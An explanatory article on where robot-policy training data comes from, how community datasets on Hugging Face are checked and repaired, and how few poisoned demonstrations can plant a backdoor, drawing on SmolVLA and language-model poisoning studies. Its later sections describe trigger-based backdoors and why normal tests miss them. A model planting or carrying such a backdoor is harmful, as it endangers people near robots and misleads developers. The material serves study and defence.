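# Data provenance and quality control for the training data of deployed autonomous systems

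## How outside data reaches a deployed policy

Data provenance is where a piece of data came from, who or what made it, and what happened to it afterwards. Quality control is finding faulty data and correcting it or keeping it out. Both matter for robots, driverless cars, drones and software agents because developers now train many of these systems on recorded examples, and a good share of those examples comes from outside the developer's organisation. A developer who uses outside data also takes in its errors and, occasionally, deliberate tampering.

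A policy is the learned program that turns what a system senses into what it does. Engineers call a policy a vision-language-action model when it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, with sensor readings, actions and a description of the task. A demonstration is an episode recorded so that a policy could learn to imitate it. Developers collect episodes in a training repository, a shared store from which they train policies. A submitter is whoever or whatever adds data to the repository, which may be the system's operator, another machine, or a third party with no tie to the developer.

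### From recording to release

Robot arms are a convenient example because public documentation covers the whole path from outside data to deployed policy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, maintains LeRobot, an open-source robotics library that works with hobbyist arms costing about 225 euros. The paper *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 16,000 datasets in the library's format from over 2,200 contributors as of September 2025.

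Recording is the first step. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Imitation Learning on Real-World Robots*, a person moves a "leader" arm by hand and the robot copies the motion while cameras film it. The submitter types a task description, such as "Grab the black cube", into the recording command. By default, one session produces 50 episodes of up to 60 seconds each, so one careless description can mislabel all 50. The operator can press the left arrow key to cancel a failed attempt and record it again, but the operator alone decides which attempts have failed. For camera placement, the tutorial's rule of thumb is that a person should be able to do the task by looking only at the camera images. Otherwise, the policy is trained on actions whose reasons aren't visible in the images.

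The software then uploads the dataset to the submitter's public page, unless the submitter has switched this off. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes a dataset as containing tables of robot positions, actions and timestamps, a video stream for each camera, and metadata giving the task descriptions, the frame rate, and the start and end of each episode. Many episodes share one file, so the boundaries are recorded only in the metadata. If the recording program does not close its files properly, they are corrupt and will not load, which makes the failure easy to notice. A wrong boundary would be worse, because the dataset would still load with the end of one attempt joined to the start of the next.

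A format check catches some of this. The company Tensor Auto publishes a training library derived from Hugging Face's code, and *Source code for opentau.datasets.utils* shows its checks. One function tests whether every expected field is present and whether each numeric array has the right type and shape. Another tests whether consecutive timestamps are one frame interval apart, within a tolerance. The task description only has to be a string, so an empty string passes, and so does "Grab the black cube" when the video shows a hand opening a drawer. The type and shape tests do not check whether an action makes physical sense.

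Labelling adds information that the format check cannot supply, most importantly whether the attempt succeeded. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) presents 3,718 episodes, of which only 600 are human demonstrations. The other 3,118 are rollouts, meaning attempts by trained policies, and 2,288 of those failed. Each episode is labelled with its outcome and the type of policy that produced it. A training script that ignored these labels and treated every episode as a demonstration would be imitating failures in about 62% of its episodes.

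Next, someone merges datasets from many submitters. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* combines 791 datasets from 46 types of robot. Merging creates faults that no single dataset contains. Training code commonly rescales sensor readings and actions by statistics such as the minimum and maximum of the whole collection. If the real joint angles run from −90 to 90 degrees, one corrupt reading of 9,000 squeezes all of them into the lowest 2% of the rescaled range. Differences between datasets can also mislead a policy. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examined OXE, the largest open-source robot dataset, and found little diversity inside its component datasets and clear gaps between them. If one laboratory always films drawers on a white table and another always films cups on a brown one, a policy can learn to use the table to decide what to do and ignore the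 instruction.

Before training, a developer may curate the merged data by choosing what to keep, correct, weight or remove. Training a small policy takes only several hours, according to the tutorial. Afterwards, the influence of any one episode is spread across the network's parameters, and the dependable way to remove it is to delete the episode from the data and retrain.

The next step is testing, for which the tutorial's example uses ten evaluation episodes. Ten episodes will expose a policy that hardly works, but a policy that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of getting through all ten without a failure. The evaluation uses the same recording command as the original demonstrations, with the policy acting in place of the person, so each test also produces new machine-made episodes in the same format. The tutorial gives these datasets names beginning with "eval", which helps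 only if the next person to merge data looks at the names.

A released policy runs on working robots and is often also posted online, where other developers can build on it. For example, *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a poisoning experiment, trained a base model from a public one and then derived three task-specific models from that base. A fault in an early model can reach developers through later models, even if they never handled the data that caused it.

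### What a policy learns from conflicting examples

The damage a bad episode does depends on how the policy learns. The usual method is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss function, and adjust the model's parameters to minimise the loss. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the demonstrated action. A common choice is squared error, the average of (policy's action − demonstrated action)² over all demonstrations.

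Take 100 demonstrations of a car in the same situation. In 90 of them the driver steers 0 degrees, and in the other 10 the driver steers 30 degrees to the right. If the policy outputs x, its loss is

(90 × x² + 10 × (x − 30)²) / 100.

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives 180x + 20(x − 30) = 0, so x = 3. The policy learns to steer 3 degrees, the average of the demonstrations. This wrong answer has a loss of 81, lower than the 90 for the right answer, steering straight ahead.

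The average steering angle is 3 degrees, but none of the 100 drivers steered at that angle. In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, holding the front wheels at 3 degrees moves it about a metre sideways over the first ten metres. The average is also sensitive to extreme values. For example, 99 demonstrations at 0 degrees and one corrupt reading of 300 would produce the same 3 degrees.

Averaging demonstrations can produce a bad action even when every demonstration is good. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) gives the example of an intersection where some drivers turn left and others right. Both turns are valid, but their average points between the two roads. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in several configurations, where the averaged joint command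 may match none of them. A developer who deletes every demonstration that disagrees with the majority will therefore discard some good ones.

Other policies model the whole distribution of demonstrated actions. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an action, so different starting noise can lead to different actions. Trained perfectly on the 100 demonstrations, such a policy would steer 0 degrees about nine times in ten and the full 30 degrees about one time in ten. A car that met the situation on ten separate occasions, choosing afresh each time, would have a 65% chance of swerving at least once. A short test can miss this rare large error, whereas the squared-error policy's small constant bias shows up in every test drive.

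Machado and Antonelo compared a policy trained with squared error to a diffusion policy. When the task was to pick a point inside any of several shapes in an image, the squared-error policy missed by 4.02 on average and the diffusion policy by 0.68. In simulated driving with no prescribed route, the diffusion policy's ability to represent several actions did not by itself make it dependable. The squared-error policy followed the same path on every repeat and averaged 125 distance units at its best, compared with 52 for the diffusion policy. At some stages of training, one run by the diffusion policy ended after 4.5 units and another reached 365. Training on both objectives together raised the average to 305.

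The one-in-ten rate assumes a policy that reproduces its training data exactly. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) looked at policies that generate actions from random noise, in situations chosen for their ambiguity, and found that the actions formed single clusters rather than distinct alternatives. When they replaced random sampling with the mean of many samples, success on a hard tool-hanging task fell only from 80% to 76%. Part of the explanation, according to Datres and colleagues, is that a smooth mapping from noise to actions has trouble reaching widely separated actions without also producing some in between. A real policy trained on the 100 demonstrations might therefore swerve less than one time in ten, or sometimes steer 10 degrees, which nobody demonstrated.

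All of this assumes that nothing in the policy's input distinguishes the ten unusual demonstrations from the other ninety. If the ten share a visible feature, such as a yellow sticker on a signpost, a network can fit all the data by steering 30 degrees when the sticker is present and 0 degrees when it is absent. Behaviour planted this way on purpose is called a backdoor, and the cue that activates it is called the trigger. Ordinary test drives would show nothing unusual because the trigger would be absent.

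### Why small errors grow

A policy's actions determine what it senses next, so one error can lead to another. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next. If a car steers 3 degrees too far, it ends up near the kerb, where the careful drivers who supplied the demonstrations seldom went. The demonstrations therefore contain little about what to do there, and the car is more likely to make a second error than it was to make the first.

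*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a policy's errors can compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at a step, measured on the situations the expert met, and let T be the number of steps. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But one early error can leave the policy in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, so the worst case is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of errors is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the worst case.

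The proposed remedy, DAgger, collects training data from the policy's own runs. The developer trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it run, and an expert then supplies the correct action for each situation the policy encountered. The developer adds these examples to the dataset and retrains the policy. Where the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the expected cost then grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. The method requires a continuing flow of data from deployed or semi-deployed systems back into training, with a person labeling each item.

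For robots, errors may grow even faster in the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there are problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The paper also identifies ways to avoid this growth, including executing short sequences of actions at a time and using demonstrations that are sufficiently "spread" over the possible situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both ideas.

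Low error on recorded demonstrations does not guarantee success when the policy runs, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, so no score computed from files can replace trials. An episode in which the operator drifts off course and comes back may be more useful than a clean one, because it covers states the policy will reach by its own mistakes. A filter that keeps only smooth episodes could remove these recoveries. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes the related point that fresh sensor readings help a robot respond to a deviation but do not ensure that its demonstrations cover the place where it ends up.

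### Telling the faults apart

The ten demonstrations at 30 degrees could have several causes, and each calls for a different response. The drivers may have meant to turn right, while the task description wrongly reads "drive straight on". This is mislabelling, a wrong or missing description without intent to harm, and correcting the text turns the ten into useful examples of a right turn. Or the description may be accurate and the drivers inattentive, in which case the demonstrations are poor and the developer should remove them or give them less weight. Or someone may have added or altered the demonstrations on purpose to change what the model learns, which is data poisoning.

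A dataset can be unrepresentative even if every episode in it is faultless. If all 100 drives took place on dry roads in daylight, none needs deleting, and inspecting them individually will not reveal the gap. The developer has to compare the collection with the conditions the system will meet, then record more data in the conditions that are missing.

Mislabelling, carelessness and poisoning can leave identical numbers in the file, and a squared-error policy learns the same 3 degrees of steering from each. Intent still affects what the developer does next, because after an honest mistake the developer can just repair ten episodes, whereas poisoning makes everything else from the same submitter suspect. To act on that suspicion, the developer needs a provenance record, which stores where each piece of data came from, who or what made it, and what anyone has done to it since.

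Developers need to ask different questions about data from operators, other machines and third parties. An operator is usually known by name and can answer questions, but may have recorded in a hurry or under conditions specific to one site. Another machine can produce many episodes and repeat the same mistake in all of them, so the record has to include the exact version of the policy that produced them. A third party may be known only by an account name, in which case the developer has only the data and any account history to go on.

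Because any of these sources can be wrong, a developer also needs a trusted test set, meaning data or trials from a controlled source that are kept out of training and used to judge the model. In the steering example, if the developer tests on a held-out part of the shared repository with the same one-in-ten fault, the policy that steers 3 degrees has a squared error of 81 and a policy that correctly steers straight has 90, so the developer releases the worse policy. On a test set of verified drives, the errors are 9 and 0, so the developer releases the correct one. A trusted test set still measures only the situations it contains. A policy with a backdoor would also have an error of 0 on those drives, unless one of them passed a signpost with a yellow sticker.

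## Hugging Face's community robot datasets

In 2025 robotics became the largest dataset category on Hugging Face. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robotics datasets for that year, against 1,145 in 2024. Many come from people with a single cheap robot arm. Cadene and colleagues list 5,161 datasets from the SO-100, a hobbyist arm, and 3,965 from its successor, the SO-101, averaging about 15 episodes each. The Panda, an arm common in research laboratories, has only 588 datasets, but they average almost 1,600 episodes. A developer who wants tens of thousands of episodes from hobbyist arms therefore has to combine recordings from hundreds of strangers.

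A person needs a robot arm and a Hugging Face account to submit data. *Prepare the recording workspace*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, shows the reader how to record a robot putting vials into a rack and save the result under their own account name. Under the tutorial's rules for accepting an episode, the gripper must close around the vial instead of pushing it, the vial must end up in the intended hole, and both cameras must show the whole task. As in Hugging Face's own tutorial, only the operator decides whether to accept an episode.

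### Faults in the uploads

Hugging Face's staff began building an automatic curation pipeline for the uploads, and the company's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) describes the faults they found in the process.

Many datasets had poor task descriptions. Some were empty, some were a single word such as "Hold" or "Up", and some were placeholders such as "task desc" that the submitter never replaced. A vision-language-action model has to learn which movements go with which instructions. Fifty drawer-opening episodes labeled "task desc" may teach it how to pull a handle, but they can't teach it to connect that movement with the instruction "open the drawer".

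Camera names were inconsistent too. Submitters name each camera's video themselves, and some used the name of the device. The name "images.laptop" sometimes meant a view of the whole scene and sometimes a view from the gripper. Software that matches cameras by name would feed both views into the same policy input.

Some episodes consisted of a single frame, which shows no movement. In other datasets, submitters had deleted data files by hand without renumbering the rest. Deleting bad episodes is sensible quality control, but gaps in the numbering break the sequence that the loading software relies on.

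Datasets also differed in how many numbers make up one action, even for the same robot. The SO-100 has six degrees of freedom, so an action would naturally have six numbers. A policy built for six cannot accept seven without a rule for cutting or padding actions, and the wrong rule can apply one joint's value to another.

Hugging Face responded with a checklist for people recording datasets. It recommends two camera views, about 30 frames per second, camera names that give the position (such as "images.top"), and task descriptions of 25 to 50 characters. It also recommends keeping the leader arm out of the picture, presumably because a policy could learn to follow the arm and then fail without it. The checklist is only advice. A year later, *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,222 public LeRobot datasets from 377 users to train a new model, and reported that such data often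 still had descriptions like "lerobot_test" and "Test run".

### Repairs for SmolVLA

SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model from Hugging Face and academic partners. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) report in *SmolVLA* that they pretrained it on 481 community datasets before adapting it to particular tasks. The datasets contain 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours at 30 frames per second. The team used only data from the SO-100 robot arm and selected datasets by number of episodes, overall data quality and frame coverage.

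The developers rewrote the task descriptions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. For each dataset, they gave the model sample frames and the existing description and asked for one short sentence of at most 30 characters, starting with a verb. One of the examples in their prompt, "Pick up the cube and place it in the box", has 40 characters. In one of their robot tests, the blue cube belongs in the left box and the red cube in the right, and "Put the blue cube in the left box" has 33. To keep to the limit, the model would have to drop words from descriptions like these, and it could easily drop one the robot needs, such as "blue" or "left".

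Shukor and colleagues give no error rate for the new descriptions. The prompt included the old description, so a plausible but false one could have survived the rewriting. Hugging Face's staff acknowledged that a description from the dataset's author is still preferable to a generated one. They edited the descriptions by hand in their *Community Dataset v1*, which contains 128 of the datasets and 11,132 episodes.

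Fang and colleagues also had a model rewrite descriptions. They wanted variety as well as accuracy, so they asked for sentences of random lengths. The number of distinct descriptions in their robot data rose from 71,121 to 146,485. This figure measures variety but not accuracy, since it would also rise if the model called the same cube red in one episode and orange in the next.

Shukor and colleagues manually assigned each camera to a type of view, put the views in the order top, wrist, side, and dropped any that were left over. They found that inconsistent camera names hurt pretraining and that a fixed order helped, but they give no figures. Fang and colleagues instead shuffled the camera order from episode to episode so that the model could not rely on any particular position. Shuffling avoids the manual sorting, but the model then has to infer the view from each image.

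Pretraining on community data raised SmolVLA's average score on three tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%. Shukor and colleagues adapted the model with 50 demonstrations of each task and tested it on a real SO-100, giving partial credit for partly finished tasks. Scores rose from 40% to 90% for stacking cubes and from 35% to 70% for sorting them, but fell from 80% to 75% for putting a cube in a box. Since the comparison is between repaired community data and no community data, it doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

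Shukor and colleagues also published a basic provenance record, listing the name of each dataset they used and the account that uploaded it. At least 14 recordings appear twice, once under their own name and once with "cropped_resized" added, so the total of 22,900 episodes probably includes duplicates. Other entries have names such as "Test_NNNN" and "push_cube_overfit". The list gives no version numbers, and owners can change their datasets after uploading them, so someone who downloads the listed datasets today may not get the data that SmolVLA was trained on.

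### From 851 datasets to 791

For Hugging Face's third community collection, staff started with 851 datasets and kept 791, which hold 50,622 episodes and about 250 hours of recording from 235 contributors and 46 robot types. The contributor and robot-type figures count account names and type labels. For example, "so100" and "so100_follower" count as separate types although both refer to the SO-100 arm. Many people probably share the account "LeRobot-worldwide-hackathon", which is one of the largest contributors, with 31 datasets. The ten largest accounts supplied 270 of the 791 datasets, so bad habits among the users of one account can affect a noticeable share of the collection.

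Hugging Face gives two reasons for removing datasets. About 15 to 20 had missing video files, which crashed training whenever the program reached an affected episode. Another 10 to 15 contained data of the wrong type, such as a list where the program needed a numeric array. These reasons account for only 25 to 35 of the 60 datasets that disappeared. Another 16 failed to convert to the required format, but the staff fixed and reprocessed them, so they should still be in the collection. Even if all 16 had been removed too, at least nine removals would have no stated reason.

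The datasets missing without explanation may have had false labels, duplicate episodes or unsuitable licences, or may have been lost by accident. Without knowing why they are missing, a developer can't apply the same cleaning rules to the next batch of uploads.

Other irregularities remain in the data, and the training code works around them. Some datasets had two cameras and others four or more, which caused thousands of errors until the staff capped the number of images at three. Where a timestamp doesn't match any video frame closely enough, the code uses the nearest frame. Many datasets have frame rates other than 30 per second. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions at a time, which would cover 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second and 5 seconds at 10, so the same prediction can represent a fast movement or a slow one.

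### What a loading test misses

Both stated reasons for removal are faults that can crash a training program. A computer can check every episode for them with little computation, but like the format checks in Tensor Auto's library, such a test does not detect a false task description. It would also accept a dataset in which every attempt failed.

The LeRobot format has room for better records. *Rollout then Recycle* labels each machine-made episode with its outcome, the type of policy, and the exact trained model that produced it. The people who released the data added these labels. The standard metadata described in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* do not record whether an attempt succeeded or whether a person or a policy was in control.

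Fang and colleagues tested the structure of each dataset, removed those that looked like evaluation runs, checked licences, and then scored three episodes from each dataset with TOPReward, an automatic score for robot attempts. They kept a dataset if its average exceeded a threshold, which was the average score of datasets that people had audited and found good. This could catch a dataset full of failures, but it would often miss a few bad episodes. Their datasets average 31 episodes, and if three of the 31 are bad, a random sample of three will miss all of them 73% of the time.

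These checks don't test whether the submitter is honest. Someone who wants to plant a behaviour can record it on a real arm, with complete files, even timing and a sensible description. Researchers have poisoned SmolVLA in an experiment. People watching the videos could find the false labels, but they might overlook a trigger that looks like an ordinary object on the table. One person could watch a single camera's view of all 250 hours at normal speed in a little over six working weeks, which a company planning to build products on the data could afford.

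### Upload rules and quality scores in 2026

In its August 2026 guide *Releasing physical AI data & models*, Hugging Face (2026) offers to review a company's dataset while it is still private. The LeRobot team checks the repository structure, format, documentation and metadata, and sends back notes. Hugging Face also asks companies to state the licence, explain how they collected and filtered the data, include a line on consent where people are involved, and describe the dataset's weaknesses. The review is only for companies that release data together with the team, so it doesn't cover hobbyists' uploads.

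Volunteers have built checks for the rest. The developer of *Trajlens*, an open-source format checker, ran it on 100 random LeRobot datasets, of which 47 did not load and 21 took too long. The developer attributes most of the loading errors to a known limitation with older versions of the format, so they are weak evidence about the data. Of the 32 datasets that the program could examine, 13 (41%) failed. The most common fault, at roughly 19%, was corruption from converting datasets from version 2.1 of the format to version 3.0, so the submitters may not be to blame.

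Some faults pass both format checks and training unnoticed. maeste (2026) describes one in *feat(datasets): add dataset diagnostics CLIs (calibration drift + episode quality)*, a proposed addition to LeRobot's code. When a person records with a leader arm, the dataset stores the leader's position as the action and the follower's position as the sensor reading. If the two arms are calibrated differently, every frame contains the same offset. The policy learns the offset and its training loss looks healthy, but the robot misses in the same direction every time. On maeste's own robot, one joint was off by about 17 degrees, which put the gripper roughly 6 centimetres out of place, and nobody noticed during recording or training. The proposed tool compares the two positions only in frames where the robot is still, because a moving follower always lags behind its leader.

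maeste proposed a second tool that looks for unusual episodes. It measures each episode's duration, top speed, idle time, final pose and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. It then lists the episodes that lie far outside the middle half of the values for that dataset. The aim is to let a person watch 8 episodes instead of 200. The tool prints a command for deleting the episodes on the list, but leaves it to the user to run it.

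Other tools combine such measurements into one score. The *robotics quality leaderboard*, a table hosted on Hugging Face, starts each dataset at 100 and subtracts 75 times the rate of physical failures such as spikes in speed or force, 75 times the rate of suspected mismatches between actions and sensor readings, and 10 times the rate of data failures such as invalid numbers. One version of the research dataset Bridge scores 97 with a physical failure rate of 0.03 and a data failure rate of 0.09. The filtered DROID dataset that Fang and colleagues released also scores 97, with no physical failures and a data failure rate of 0.3. Datasets with quite different faults can therefore get the same score, and the score does not depend on whether the task descriptions are true.

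### Automatic scores and useful variety

Calibra's *Dataset Integrity* offers a broader set of checks, including timestamps, frozen or blurred cameras, jerky motion and the variety of recorded movements. In the forum thread *Calibra v0.7.1*, a user ran the program on six well-known public datasets. It found at least one critical motion fault in each and returned the code that signals an automated pipeline to stop. Discarding every dataset with a critical fault would have excluded all six, including one used to train a policy that succeeded in 83% of 500 test episodes.

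The motion checks did detect a real difference in a task of inserting one object into another, where jerk spikes occurred at a rate of 24.9% in scripted demonstrations and 0.64% in human ones. The spikes come from the way scripted motion runs from waypoint to waypoint and aren't evidence that the demonstrations are bad. The user also found that Calibra had skipped its camera checks on all six datasets because it could not yet read their video format, and that its machine-readable output left this out. Anyone reading that output could not have told a passed check from one that never ran. Calibra's developer accepted the criticism and promised changes.

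A reply in an earlier thread, *Introducing Calibra*, argues more generally against deleting data by score. A long or jerky episode may be a clumsy demonstration, but it may also show the arm meeting resistance, hesitating and making a useful recovery. The reply points to a similar dispute over a proposal to give LeRobot datasets an overall score, where one concern was that rewarding consistency would penalise useful variety. One suggestion was to show the consistency measures separately or make them optional.

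An unusual episode is worth inspecting, but removing it may not improve the policy. Calibra's published benchmark doesn't settle whether it does, because its detailed evaluation used one dataset and measured how well a model predicted held-out movements, not whether a robot completed the task. The ranking of the selection methods also changed with the share of the data they kept. To find out whether deletion helps, a developer has to train policies with and without the flagged episodes and compare their success rates, which takes far more work than computing a score.

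## Experiments with poisoned robot demonstrations

None of the checks on Hugging Face's community datasets tests whether a submitter is honest, so it matters how many episodes a dishonest submitter would need to poison a model. In July 2026, Stefan Bühler and Mark Schutera published *!Imperio, smolVLA*, an experiment on this question using the SmolVLA model, the LeRobot software and an SO-101 arm, a setup that many hobbyists own.

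### Three poisoned episodes among 323

The robot had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and place it on a black square. An operator who knew the equipment recorded 400 demonstrations of 15 seconds each. Bühler and Schutera used 320 for training and held back 80 for testing. They trained a base model on the 320 clean demonstrations, then continued training separate copies of it on three datasets: the 320 clean demonstrations alone, the same 320 plus one poisoned demonstration, and the same 320 plus three poisoned demonstrations.

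Each poisoned episode was an altered copy of a clean one. Its task description had the word "!Imperio" added, and its actions sent the arm to one fixed position whatever the cameras showed. A policy with this backdoor should work normally until an instruction contains that word, then stop doing its task.

Bühler and Schutera tested each model on the real arm with normal instructions and with instructions that had the word at the beginning, middle or end. They used three wordings for each of these four kinds of instruction and made ten attempts at each wording, for 120 trials per model and 360 in all. A trial succeeded if the robot placed the brick on the square within 30 seconds.

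| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success with a normal instruction (30 trials) | Success with the trigger word (90 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0.0% |

With normal instructions, all three models succeeded about half the time. Bühler and Schutera attribute the modest rate to the random brick positions, the time limit, limited computing power and hardware noise. With only thirty trials per model, two models' success rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment therefore shows that poisoning did not severely impair normal behaviour, but it could have missed a ten-point drop in the success rate.

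The model trained without poisoned data also did worse when the word was present, succeeding in 27.8% of trials, probably because an instruction containing a strange word is harder to interpret. The fair baseline for the poisoned models is therefore 27.8%, not 50%. One poisoned episode cut successes from 25 in 90 trials to 6, a larger drop than chance would plausibly produce, and three poisoned episodes cut them to zero.

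The two poisoned models failed in different ways. Bühler and Schutera also compared each model's predicted joint positions with the recorded ones in the 80 held-out episodes. They scored the errors on a scale where 1 is the smallest error in the experiment and 0 the largest. Given the trigger word, the model trained with three poisoned episodes scored 0.17 because it sent the arm to the planted position. The model trained with one poisoned episode scored 0.94 with or without the word. Its arm moved in roughly the right way but still failed to deliver the brick.

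The position of the word in the instruction made little difference. The word always came first in training, but the model trained with one poisoned episode succeeded in only 3 of 30 trials with the word at the beginning, 1 of 30 with it in the middle and 2 of 30 with it at the end.

### Why so few episodes were enough

In the steering example, the ten drivers who turned moved the policy by only 3 degrees because the other ninety steered straight in the same situation. The poisoned robot episodes face no such conflict, because none of the 320 clean episodes contains the trigger word. Like the yellow sticker on the signpost, the word distinguishes the poisoned episodes from the clean ones, so one policy can fit both. The policy learns the response to the word more slowly because the share of poisoned data is small, but no clean episode trains it to respond differently to the word.

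Three poisoned episodes can also provide many training examples, because a policy learns from individual frames. At 30 frames per second, a 15-second episode contains 450 frames, so three episodes would supply 1,350 examples, all with the same target position for the arm. Learning that one position is much easier than learning to pick up a brick from anywhere on a bench.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes how strong a trigger has to be as the poisoned share of the data shrinks, using a network small enough to solve exactly. A trigger's strength is how far it moves an input away from normal data. If the network can only reweight fixed features of its input, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the network can learn new features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the same cut requires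 a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments with small image classifiers showed the same gap. Robot policies also learn features, so a security estimate based on a network with fixed features would be too optimistic. The exact ratios were derived for a single artificial neuron and may not carry over to a robot.

### Why ordinary tests miss the backdoor

A developer who tested the three models with normal instructions would have found the same 50% for each. A thousand more trials would not have revealed the attack, because trials without the trigger measure only the behaviour that the attacker did not change.

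Careless errors are easier to notice than backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared wrong labels with backdoors in simple image classifiers. Wrong labels visibly reduced normal accuracy. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of images with the trigger, but lowered accuracy on normal images by at most 3.3 percentage points. The largest drop came when 20% of the data was poisoned. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the effect on normal accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so cutting the share tenfold makes the effect about a hundred times smaller. Backdoors with the fewest poisoned examples are therefore the hardest to see in accuracy figures.

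Further training on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for small language models, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor survived, and they write that capability tests on clean inputs gave "no hint" of it.

A developer could search for the trigger by adding unusual words to the robot's instructions. Testing 10,000 words on a real arm for 30 seconds each would take 83 hours and produce some false alarms, since even the clean model did worse with a strange word. Software can search faster by feeding the policy recorded images and checking whether a word changes its predicted actions. This would probably have exposed the model trained with three poisoned episodes, whose score fell from 0.94 to 0.17, but it would have missed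 the model trained with one, whose score did not change. A search through single words also finds nothing if the trigger is a phrase or an object on the table.

### The number or the share of poisoned items

SmolVLA's developers pretrained it on about 22,900 community episodes. Bühler and Schutera applied the 1% poisoning rate from their experiment to this collection and concluded that an attacker would have to contribute about 230 poisoned episodes. They called it an open question whether the attack works at that scale. Their projection assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned episodes. If it depends on their number instead, a few might be enough however large the collection grows.

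The largest study of this question concerns language models. It was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The amount of clean text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

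The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the training text in every model, the largest would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they adapted an existing model with 8 billion parameters. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success for a given number of poisoned examples. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. That would fit the robot result, because the clean data never contains the cue, so training on it does not penalise the model's response to the cue. However, when they continued training on clean text alone,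 the backdoor slowly weakened.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour, varying poisoned and clean data separately in 161 training runs of a language model that uses software tools. No backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data. As in the earlier study, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed was three times as large.

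Earlier work had suggested that attacks get harder as models grow. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), a model with 7 billion parameters needed a poisoned share of 3%, one with 13 billion needed at least 5%, and one with 30 billion at least 10%. The researchers tested all three on the same dataset, so a larger share also meant more poisoned items, and it is unclear which of the two mattered. The result still conflicts with Souly and colleagues' finding that model size makes no difference. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the backdoor grew stronger in larger models.

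The SmolVLA experiment can't show whether the success of poisoning in robots depends on the number of poisoned episodes or their share of the data. All three datasets contained 320 clean episodes, so three poisoned episodes always made up about 1%. A direct test would add three and then about 30 poisoned episodes to 3,200 clean ones. Three would work as well there as they did among 320 if the number matters, but only the 30 would work if the share matters.

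Repeating the training would also help. Bühler and Schutera trained one model on each dataset, and near the threshold the outcome can depend on chance. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same amounts of poisoned and clean data, changing only the random starting conditions. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Another set of three robot models might therefore show a weaker effect from one poisoned episode, or a complete failure.

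The trigger matters as well. *State Backdoor* (2026) tested SmolVLA on the same type of arm, with 100 demonstrations per task and a slight change in the arm's starting position as the trigger. Poisoning about 10% of the data gave an attack success rate above 90%. That is ten times the share in the "!Imperio" experiment and roughly three times the number of episodes, so neither figure transfers from one trigger to another. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) made a real arm complete a different task chosen by the attacker in 46 of 80 trials, with about 1% of demonstrations poisoned. However, the attacker in that experiment also controlled the training, which someone who only uploads data does not.

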